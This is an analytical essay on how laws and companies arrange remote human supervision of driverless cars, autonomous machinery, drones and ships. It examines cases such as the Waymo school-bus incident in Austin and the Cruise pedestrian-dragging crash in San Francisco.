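The case for requiring supervisors to work in the country depends on who holds the legal duties. Switzerland requires its operators to work in Switzerland because, according to ASTRA, it would otherwise have to apply its traffic and criminal law abroad and regulate the transfer of personal data. If the law puts duties on the individual supervisor, the authorities must be able to reach that person. If a company with offices in the country holds all the duties, the argument is weaker, and the remaining concerns are local knowledge, security and the quality of the connection. A competent operator in Manila with a good connection may well judge a blocked lane as reliably as one in Arizona.

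### Work machines, drones and ships

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers autonomous mobile machinery such as driverless loaders. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising such a machine, but its requirements concern the machine's design, so they fall on the manufacturer. If the machine needs a supervisory function, that function must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. It may let the supervisor only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or on a screen.

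The supervisor of a loader thus has a narrower role than a technical supervisor, with no power to approve an unusual manoeuvre. However, the Regulation requires that the machine be unable to run when the supervisory function is inactive, a safeguard that road law could copy. This prevents a company from saving money by leaving the system switched off, but the company could still leave it unstaffed.

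In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly out of their operators' sight. The rule would shift responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, according to a guide to drone law by SkyTrade, a drone-airspace company. The organisation would have to appoint an operations supervisor. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) describes this person as responsible for overall safety, compliance and the adequacy of staff training. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA calling the supervisor "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft".

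A different person, the flight coordinator, would do the work closest to remote supervision. AirData, which sells software for managing drone fleets, describes the coordinator as monitoring flights in real time, intervening when needed and overseeing more than one aircraft. But SkyTrade notes that a flight needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one, so the manufacturer would decide whether anybody watches. That makes some sense, since the manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but it also has an interest in selling drones that need few staff. The proposal caps the size of some fleets, such as 100 active aircraft for parcel delivery under the lighter form of permit, but these caps do not specify how many aircraft one person may supervise.

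Part 108 was not yet final on 3 December 2026, so its personnel rules could still change. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July and that the statutory deadline was 7 December.

Maritime rules place the duty on one person more firmly than any road law does. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has written a code for autonomous ships, printed in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the ship does by itself. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and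 each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

The people in the remote centre also have more duties than a technical supervisor. Under the code, they should check the system's decisions where appropriate, override it if required, and always be ready to take over its functions. That readiness is a reasonable demand for one ship, but for six it is reasonable only if the ships are unlikely to need taking over at the same time. Where the remote staff stand watch, there must be enough of them to cover every watch.

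The code allows one centre to run several ships, and its rules on safe manning do not fix a ratio of staff to ships. Each ship has its own document setting out the minimum crew, ashore or afloat, and the centre needs a common watch plan that every flag authority involved must approve. Screens that show alerts from several ships must sort them by ship and let staff pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which is a good rule because a failed satellite link could affect every ship at once.

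The code also deals with growth better than the Swiss ordinance does. If a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. Adding machines changes the supervision ratio, so that is a natural time to check it.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the expected start of a mandatory version.

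### The answers side by side

| Law | Who holds the duty | Continuous watching | Power to approve or stop | Fixed ratio or response time | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A natural person | No | Technical supervisor; passengers can also stop the vehicle | Neither | In force |
| Switzerland | A natural person; the keeper must provide staff and equipment | No | Operator | Neither, but the canton checks staffing | In force since March 2025 |
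| Japan | The permit holder, which appoints a supervisor | Of the monitoring equipment | Supervisor must end operation if the equipment fails | Neither | In force since April 2023 |
| United Kingdom | A licensed operator, normally a company | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Licensing not yet in force |
| California, AB 1777 | The manufacturer | Not in this statute | Emergency officials can order vehicles out of an area | Two minutes to redirect vehicles | Applies since July 2026 |
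| Texas | The company | Not in the statutes | No supervisory role in the statutes | Neither | New regulations in 2026 |
| EU machinery | The manufacturer, for the design | No, but the supervisory function must be active | Supervisor can start, stop or move the machine to safety | Neither | Applies from January 2027 |
| US drones, Part 108 | The company, with an operations supervisor | Only if the manufacturer's instructions require a coordinator | Flight coordinator can intervene | Caps on some fleets | Final rule under review on 3 December |
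| Autonomous ships | One human master at a time | By watches | Master and remote operators can override | No ratio; crewing documents for each ship | Voluntary since July 2026 |

None of the road laws in force sets the number of vehicles per supervisor. This is defensible while the technology changes every few months, but it leaves the decision to whoever approves the service or, in Texas and California, largely to the company.

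### A named person or a licensed company

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known argument against relying on a named person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

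One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators took this to mean that it was closed, and much of the early blame went to them. Remote supervisors are in a similar position, because they know little about a vehicle beyond what it sends them.

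In a harder case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the test driver on board was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, since watching the road was the job. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for failing to supervise its test drivers, and the driver's conviction fixed neither problem. Elish's argument therefore applies even when the human is at fault, because a person's real mistake can distract from decisions that somebody else made months earlier.

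The case for a personal duty is still strong. Only a person can stay sober, hold a driving licence or look at a picture before approving a manoeuvre. If the law places duties only on the company, a tired employee on the night shift may assume that a colleague has dealt with the request. The code for ships prevents this by requiring one master at a time and a proper handover. It also preserves the master's "overriding authority", an old principle of shipping that lets the master put safety before the owner's schedule. A personal statutory duty gives an employee similar grounds for refusing a manager who wants the vehicles to keep moving.

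According to the news site gCaptain, the code gives the master command responsibility when no officer is on the bridge. Assigning responsibility does not show that the master could have prevented an accident. gCaptain also reports that IMO's review had found key issues unresolved, including the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability for autonomous decisions. A master at sea can look out of the window, send someone to the engine room and slow down, while a master ashore has the same responsibility but depends on a data link, sensors and software that other people chose. To make up for this, the code calls for the master to have ample time, enough information and the means to intervene. If a shipping company provides none of these and the master remains responsible "at all times", Elish's description fits very well.

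Her argument supports making each party responsible for what it controls. The person who approves a manoeuvre should be responsible for looking at the pictures, and the company for the number of vehicles, the training, the connection and the software, which the supervisor cannot change during a shift. Licences suit these duties because an authority can suspend a licence before anyone gets hurt, whereas a claim against a supervisor usually comes afterwards.

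Switzerland comes closest to this division. The operator must review proposed manoeuvres and stop the vehicle when necessary, while the keeper must ensure that an operator supervises it and has working equipment. The ordinance fines operators only for deliberate breaches of their duties, but it does not set this limit for keepers. If the keeper is a company, it must also name a natural person who is responsible for meeting the keeper's duties. This would probably be a manager, who has a say over staffing and budgets and is therefore better placed to bear a personal duty than the operator on shift.

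Even this division leaves one common situation unclear. A supervisor may miss a request because eleven others arrived in the same minute. Formally, the supervisor is at fault for not acting in good time, but the underlying problem is the company's staffing decision. The law should excuse a supervisor who had more requests than one person could handle and hold the company responsible. Applying this rule would require a record of how many requests were waiting. The Swiss vehicle recorder stores the messages between vehicle and operator and any break in the connection, so an investigator could reconstruct the queue by combining the records of the whole fleet.

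## How a vehicle asks and a person approves

Under German and Swiss law, a driverless vehicle is expected to propose an unusual manoeuvre and a person is expected to clear it, but the companies decide most details of the exchange. The best public descriptions of it are in letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Markey in February and March 2026, several of which explain what happens when a vehicle requests help. The person who responds is called an agent, a specialist or a tactician, depending on the company. All of them are remote supervisors, and nearly all of their work is remote assistance.

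### One request from start to finish

The vehicle starts the exchange. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explained that Aurora's driverless lorries send a trigger in certain situations where human judgement would help, such as an unusual road closure. The robotaxi company Waymo has a lower threshold for requesting help. According to Waymo's letter, its cars send a request when more context might be useful, even if the driving system could confidently carry on without it. The system keeps working on the problem while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anybody answers.

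A count of Waymo's requests would therefore overstate how often its cars need a person, and Waymo gives this as one reason the raw number is immaterial. The overstatement is instead a reason to also publish the share of cases in which a person's input changes the car's plan. Markey had asked for that share as well as how often the cars send requests.

What the requests are about changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions at Motional, another robotaxi developer, concerned unusual stationary obstacles, such as the broken-down van. After Motional's cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects, that share fell to about 6%, according to Motional's letter. Both figures are shares of all interactions, so we can't tell from them whether the total number also fell.

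A vehicle must also detect that a situation is unusual before it can request help. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one that tried to drive past a California police car weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan does not mention a request for help, and a confident misreading of the scene would not trigger one.

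When a vehicle requests help, it sends data and a question. A Motional car comes to a safe stop, then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, supervisors suggest or approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This resembles the approval in German law. Waymo's cars may request a path round an obstacle or a fact about the scene, and some requests concern only whether the cabin is empty or clean.

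Waymo's software then matches each request with a free supervisor certified for that type of request. Supervisors aren't assigned to particular cars. They answer, usually within seconds, and return to a common pool. The person who gets the question about the van has probably never seen that car before and doesn't know what it was doing a minute earlier. Waymo reserves collisions and other complicated events for a more experienced team in the United States.

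According to Tesla's letter, its supervisors cannot connect to a car at will because internal software assigns every connection. This helps privacy and security, but it also means that an idle supervisor can't check on a car that hasn't sent a request and notice, for example, that a camera has slipped out of place.

The supervisor may approve the vehicle's plan, replace it or supply the missing fact. If a Motional car plans to wait at a blocked pick-up area, for example, the supervisor might have it make two lane changes to go round the area instead. The driving system then checks the supervisor's answer before acting on it. May Mobility's system must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it if road conditions require it.

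The vehicle can veto a person's advice, and Waymo points to a video in which this works well. A supervisor suggests a path, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the supervisor proposes that it rejoin the road, and it drives on.

Finally, the companies log the exchange. May Mobility writes each suggestion to the vehicle's log and records its supervisors' screens throughout their shifts, but does not keep the raw data behind the images. Aurora starts recording when a supervisor opens the software and links the session to that person's user ID. Both practices go further than the German list of data, which omits the images the supervisor saw.

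Some of what the letters describe goes beyond remote assistance. Tesla lets its supervisors drive a car remotely as a last resort, taking direct control at no more than 2 mph and driving at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a supervisor prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but had never used it outside training.

### What the car does while it waits

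A supervisor may be busy, or the connection may fail, so the vehicle needs a safe action it can take without an answer. Interiano wrote that Aurora's safety requirements assume nobody replies. The lorry then carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If a Motional supervisor can't resolve a problem, the car remains in its minimal-risk state and the company may send someone to it. May Mobility's software blocks expired commands, so a late approval can't move a shuttle after the situation has changed.

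Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thinks that whether a car is a Level 4 vehicle depends partly on what it does while it waits. His test in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* is whether the system keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal-risk state, and he has long wanted SAE to set a minimum standard for that state. The traffic jams happened during a power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo cars appeared to stop in junctions and live lanes while requests to confirm dark traffic lights piled up, according to The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*. Stopping in a junction avoids one danger but creates another, so Smith's minimum standard seems worth having.

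### Why a short delay matters less for advice

Latency is the time data take to travel between the vehicle and the supervisor. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff collected the companies' figures in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the seven replies. A dash marks a figure the report does not give.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
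| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the company's letter, compares the company's latency to the blink of an eye. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is more concerned and cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also notes that neither research nor a federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance, so each company sets its own.

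The danger for remote driving is easy to work out. At 35 mph a car covers about 4.7 metres in 300 milliseconds. A remote driver would see a cyclist swerve when the car was already that much closer, and the command to brake would then need time to travel back. With Motional's two figures added together, the car would have gone about six metres before it began to respond, even if the driver reacted instantly. (Motional does not allow remote driving.)

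Advice is less urgent, because the car's own system brakes for the cyclist. Latency is also a small part of the wait. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the supervisor's time to look and reply, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, the roughly fifth of a second that a supervisor in the Philippines adds to the round trip is about 4% of the wait.

Most of the delay that matters for advice therefore comes from the human. A pedestrian can walk seven metres in five seconds, so the picture the supervisor relied on may be badly out of date however fast the network is. Zoox's lawyer wrote in the company's letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on stale pictures if it conflicted with reality or presented a safety risk. To do this, the car has to check the supervisor's answer against the scene at the moment it moves off.

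Markey's staff worry that May Mobility's worst-case latency of half a second may be too long in a dangerous situation. But a faster connection would not make a design acceptable if the vehicle needed a person's answer within half a second to avoid a crash, because people can't understand an unfamiliar scene that quickly. A limit on the total time to an answer would be more useful than a limit on latency, and it would need a rule for what the vehicle does when the time runs out.

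### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, with no barrier between the two directions.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo asked its remote supervisor, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the supervisor,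 in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The arrangement worked as intended until the human answered. The car detected a possible school bus, stopped, and asked a person to resolve the one thing it was unsure of. The answer made the outcome worse, because the car would have been legal and safe if it had stayed stopped until the bus left.

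Waymo traced a series of school-bus violations the previous autumn to its own software in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo had built its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. In January, by contrast, the car correctly stayed stopped until a person's mistake led to the same violation.

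Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported a further violation on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA wants to know what caused the incidents. If wrong answers from supervisors caused some of them, changing how the car gives way to buses won't be enough.

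The NTSB has not published what the supervisor saw or how long they looked. Markey's staff ask whether the supervisor had a US driving licence and whether latency had made the pictures out of date. Neither a missing licence nor latency seems a likely explanation. The supervisor was in Novi, in the United States, so they probably had a US licence, and a rule keeping all supervisors in the country would not have prevented this mistake. Waymo's typical latency to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the car had been standing by the bus long enough for four other cars to pass.

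The wording of the question may have played a part. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could answer either. "No" also sends the car forward, so a supervisor who overlooks the stop arms or presses "No" by mistake releases the car. These are guesses about one case, and the NTSB may find something else. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

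### Why the veto did not help

The car could have rejected the answer, but it drove on, probably mainly because of how the arrangement works. A car that asks because it can't tell whether the signals are active has little basis for rejecting the answer.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose supervisors answer such questions wrongly one time in fifty. If the car estimates from its own cameras that there is a 50% chance the signals are active, a "No" reduces that to 2%. If its estimate is 99%, the same "No" reduces it only to about 67%, and the car has good reason to stay where it is. So a vehicle that weighs the evidence sensibly overrules a person when it is confident and gives way when it is uncertain, which is when it most needs the person to be right.

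The calculation favors the supervisor because it assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the car's. Both rely on the same cameras, so if low sun hides the flashing lamps from the software, it may also hide them from a supervisor in Michigan. The supervisor's answer then adds less information than the software assumes. However, Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed alone, and in those cases the car's own assessment supports its veto.

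The German rule requires both the supervisor's approval and the vehicle's own check before an unusual manoeuvre. If the vehicle's check treats the supervisor's answer as fact, a mistake in that answer can pass both.

A check for physical danger can also miss a hazard that is not yet visible, because it deals mainly with what the sensors have already found. In the recall report, Waymo stressed that a car driving past a stopped school bus still had all its sensors and could detect people and avoid collisions. That may well be true, but the car was breaking the law. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child hidden from both drivers and cameras may run out from behind one.

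Adding a legal check to the collision check would not have caught the Austin error, because the car would have applied the law to the false information that no signals were active, and without active signals it was free to go. The vehicle also can't simply refuse every illegal manoeuvre, since it sometimes asks for permission to break a rule, as when it needs to cross the solid line to pass the van. In such cases the vehicle can check for danger, but only the supervisor can judge whether breaking the rule is justified.

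A better safeguard would require stronger evidence for moving than for staying stopped. Even a 2% chance that children are boarding is too high when the alternative is to wait a minute. Before passing a stopped school bus, the car could require the same answer from a second supervisor who had not seen the first answer, or wait until its own cameras clearly showed that the bus's signals were off. This would hold up traffic behind buses that were only parked and take up more of the supervisors' time, but these drawbacks seem small for a short list of situations such as school buses, red lights and level crossings.

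### The companies' answer

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. Nuro wrote that its system overrides input that could create a safety risk. Waymo wrote that its cars reject unsafe path suggestions based on real-time conditions, and that it validates this with every software release. Waymo also had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025, and the audit included several days at one of Waymo's centres.

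Markey's staff think the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and they are partly right. As far as the NTSB has reported, no child was in the car's path, so the case does not show that a Waymo would follow a supervisor's advice into a pedestrian. It does not contradict the companies' claim if "dangerous" means "about to hit something". But a parent would probably also call it dangerous to drive past a bus while children are boarding, and in that sense the claim is false.

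Other incidents make the narrow version less reassuring. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, according to Claims Journal, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Whether a supervisor was involved is not public.

The companies could settle much of this by giving the vehicle wrong answers on purpose in simulation and counting how many it refused, with separate results for paths, approvals and questions of fact. None of the letters contains such a figure. The cyclist in Waymo's video suggests that the vehicle would do well on paths, because it can compare a path with what its sensors detect. A false "No" about a school bus is much harder to refuse. The TÜV SÜD audit, as Waymo describes it, covered training, daily practice and whether the work was assistance and not driving. Those things are worth auditing, but they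 don't establish how often the answers are wrong or what the car does with a wrong one.

### Other wrong answers

Few mistakes by remote supervisors have become public. In May 2021, a Waymo car was trying to turn right into a street where orange cones blocked the lane. It sent a request for help, and Waymo later told the passenger that the remote specialist had "provided incorrect guidance", according to a news story reproduced on techyes.pages.dev. The car could not easily resume its route, and a roadside team had to complete the trip. The error delayed the trip, but no injuries were reported.

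A more serious case occurred in San Francisco in January 2024. According to Waymo's crash report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), a car waiting at a red light moved off before the light changed. It detected a moped crossing the junction and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. There was no contact, and Waymo reported no injuries. Press coverage that March attributed the car's movement to a remote supervisor's mistaken command.

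If that is right, the vehicle's safeguard did what the companies promise. It did not keep the car from running the red light, but it stopped the car before it hit anyone. The rider still ended up on the ground because other people react to a car that breaks the rules, and the collision check cannot control how they react.

The crash report does not mention a remote supervisor, so anyone searching the public reports for errors in remote advice would have missed it. Markey had asked the companies to describe every crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that there had been none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Zoox pointed to its crash reports, which it said would include any such role.

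Remote supervisors also give good advice, but it is even less likely than their mistakes to make the news. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a supervisor in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. There is no public count of requests or mistakes, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how often supervisors are wrong.

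Outsiders had witnessed or recorded the mistakes that became public. A passenger was sitting in the car at the cones, and a moped rider fell in front of the car in San Francisco. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras that the school district had mounted on its buses to catch drivers who fail to stop. Without them, only Waymo would have had a record of the wrong answer. Regulators could make such errors easier to find by requiring crash reports to include whether the vehicle had requested help shortly beforehand and what answer it got. Cases like the one in Austin, where there was no crash to report, would need a separate duty to report traffic violations that followed a supervisor's advice.

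## How a vehicle is stopped from a distance

The supervisor's other main power is deactivation, a request to stop that the driving system carries out with its own cameras, map, steering and brakes. Deactivation does not cut the car's power, as the red button on a machine tool does, because a car that lost all power at 50 km/h would roll on with nothing steering it.

### From the trigger to the standstill

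A stop can begin with an order from the supervisor, a passenger pressing a button, a fault the vehicle detects in itself, or a broken link to the control room. The vehicle does much the same thing in every case. It slows down, looks for a place to stop, stops there and switches on its hazard lights.

A lost connection can stop a vehicle in the way a dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go. Several companies design their vehicles to stop safely if the connection fails, according to their letters to Senator Markey. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, which Motional describes as "an abundance of caution", suggesting that the cars could often have driven on. But the supervisor can't see the stopped car or talk to its passengers until the connection returns, so somebody may have to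 go to the car. A network failure can also cut off and stop a whole fleet at once.

The companies' letters contain much less about stops that a supervisor orders. Motional's staff may direct a car to stop safely while they assess an emergency scene or an unusual stretch of road. Tesla's letter gives examples of commands its staff can send, including short nudges forwards or backwards, reboots and new destinations. The examples don't include an order to stop, though the list may be incomplete.

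If a defect forces a vehicle into a minimal-risk state, the German ordinance published on Gesetze im Internet requires the vehicle to drive to its stopping place using a special emergency driving function, at walking pace and with its hazard lights on. It may go faster only while braking to that speed. At 5 km/h, a shuttle needs almost two and a half minutes to reach a lay-by 200 metres away, while other traffic approaches from behind.

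All these stops depend on the equipment that may have caused the problem. The shuttle whose camera has slipped in its mount places the kerb too far to the right. If a passenger complains and the supervisor deactivates the shuttle, it will use the same camera to pull over and may drive up onto the pavement. Stopping in its lane would be safer for pedestrians, but the supervisor would have to know what kind of fault it was to choose that option.

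### How much driving the vehicle can still do

Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, sorted faults into five "degraded states" by how much driving ability the car had left. The list is in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator.

| State | Condition of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A minor fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
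| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| DS3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system; a backup takes over | Slows gradually while steering clear of places such as junctions |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

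A car with a mild fault can continue to a good place to stop, while a car with a serious one stops more or less where it is. A car whose sensors barely work should not cross two lanes to reach a lay-by. The vehicles that most need help are therefore the most likely to be stopped in traffic.

The term "minimal-risk" is misleading, because the risk need not be minimal. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE describes the equivalent state only as stable and stopped, to reduce the risk of a crash.

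### When standing still is the danger

Drivers may run into a car that stops without warning. After three reports of rear-end collisions, NHTSA opened an inquiry in December 2022 into Cruise cars that braked unexpectedly or became immobilised, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise later recalled 1,194 vehicles because their older software might brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or another vehicle approached from behind.

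A stopped car can also hold up an ambulance. Koopman mentions numerous incidents before October 2023 in which Cruise's cars interfered with emergency responders or clogged the streets of San Francisco. The German ordinance requires manufacturers to make it possible for emergency crews to shut down the autonomous functions after an accident, safely and visibly, so that the vehicle cannot move by itself. This protects firefighters working in front of the vehicle, but it doesn't clear the lane for an ambulance unless somebody on the spot can move the vehicle by hand.

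A car should move at once if it is blocking an ambulance, but stay exactly where it is if a person is lying under it. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car moved with a person under it.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but still hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped.

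The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

In a technical analysis included in Cruise's investigation report, the engineering consultancy Exponent traced this second movement to the software misclassifying the collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, whether a car pulled over or stayed put after a collision depended on who else was involved, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the impact seemed. Just before the car hit her, the pedestrian was so low and close to it that its lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) picked up only her raised leg, which stuck out to one side. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have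 led to an emergency stop.

The vehicle was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on Cruise's map, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's self-monitoring therefore had no fault to report at the moment of the decision, and a backup driving system relying on the same diagnosis would not have helped. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and investigated before driving on.

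The car stopped dragging the woman because her body resisted its movement, which made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others. The car registered this as a fault 5.8 seconds after the impact and began to stop, coming to rest three seconds later. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout.

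### Could a supervisor have stopped it?

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already dragging the pedestrian. One of them saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. The car stopped about four seconds after they connected, which was realistically too soon for anyone to understand the scene and send an effective order.

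Deactivation, the obvious order, might also have been the wrong one for the Cruise car. Under German law, deactivation sends a vehicle to a minimal-risk state, and the car was already on its way to one. A supervisor would have needed a different command that made the car brake immediately, wherever it was. Control rooms need both commands, and the supervisor has to know a good deal about the scene to choose between them.

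Koopman proposes that after a detected collision, the car should stay where it is until a remote person has looked and the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. The wait in San Francisco would have been short, since the remote staff were connected within seconds. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier strandings may have pushed Cruise towards clearing the road quickly.

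Cruise instead updated its collision-detection software, and with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update improves the car's diagnosis of a collision, but the car still acts on that diagnosis without waiting for a person. Waiting would protect the pedestrian even when the diagnosis is wrong, provided the car has detected that it hit something.

Waiting for a remote supervisor after a collision can be dangerous on a motorway, where a car that stays in its lane risks a second and worse crash, perhaps with passengers still inside. If the first crash has broken the radio link, no supervisor can respond. It would make sense to require the wait on city streets, with a time limit, and to let the car pull over by itself on fast roads.

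Waymo's cars generally do not seem to wait for staff before stopping. According to Waymo's letter, a request to confirm a collision should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not they confirm it. Waymo does not explain in the letter how the car determines that nobody is underneath it.

Cruise estimated that its defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This was rare for a company that had driven about five million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026, and at that rate an equally frequent defect would cause such a collision every two and a half to 25 weeks. Remote supervisors can't be expected to have seen such a case before, so they need to practise it in simulation.

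Cruise's repair will not be tested on that scale. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, notes that the recall covered 950 vehicles and that Cruise had since ceased operations.

### What remote staff did after a crash

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried into the road between two stationary vehicles. The Waymo braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

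The car did the emergency braking by itself. After calling 911, the remote agent in Michigan directed the car to the kerb a little further on, where it stayed until the police came. The child was out of the road, so moving the car was a fairly easy decision. The NTSB has not published how long the car stood in the lane, or why it stayed there when Waymo's cars are designed to pull over without waiting for staff. Still, calling for help before moving the car was sensible, and it left time to check the scene.

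In San Francisco, a bystander called emergency services about two minutes after the impact. There is no sign that anyone working for Cruise did. When responders arrived, they used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it in place. Koopman recommends that remote staff call emergency services whenever they have any reason to think someone may be hurt. This would cause some false alarms, but a supervisor hundreds of miles away can't count on a bystander to call.

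Remote staff must also report what they see to their own company. Staff in Arizona described the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise rated it as minor for the first two hours. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told the company's crisis team. Two people in that centre had seen parts of the event as it happened. A short form with fixed questions, such as whether the vehicle moved after the impact, might have revealed this within minutes.

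### Restarting under the German ordinance

Section 14(3) of the German ordinance governs how a stopped vehicle gets going again. Before ending a minimal-risk state, the technical supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If the vehicle has no steering wheel or other conventional controls, only the supervisor can initiate its exit from that state.

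If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must have the vehicle driven manually until it is properly repaired, so someone has to go to the vehicle. A vehicle with conventional controls must also block any attempt to switch the autonomous function back on while the fault persists.

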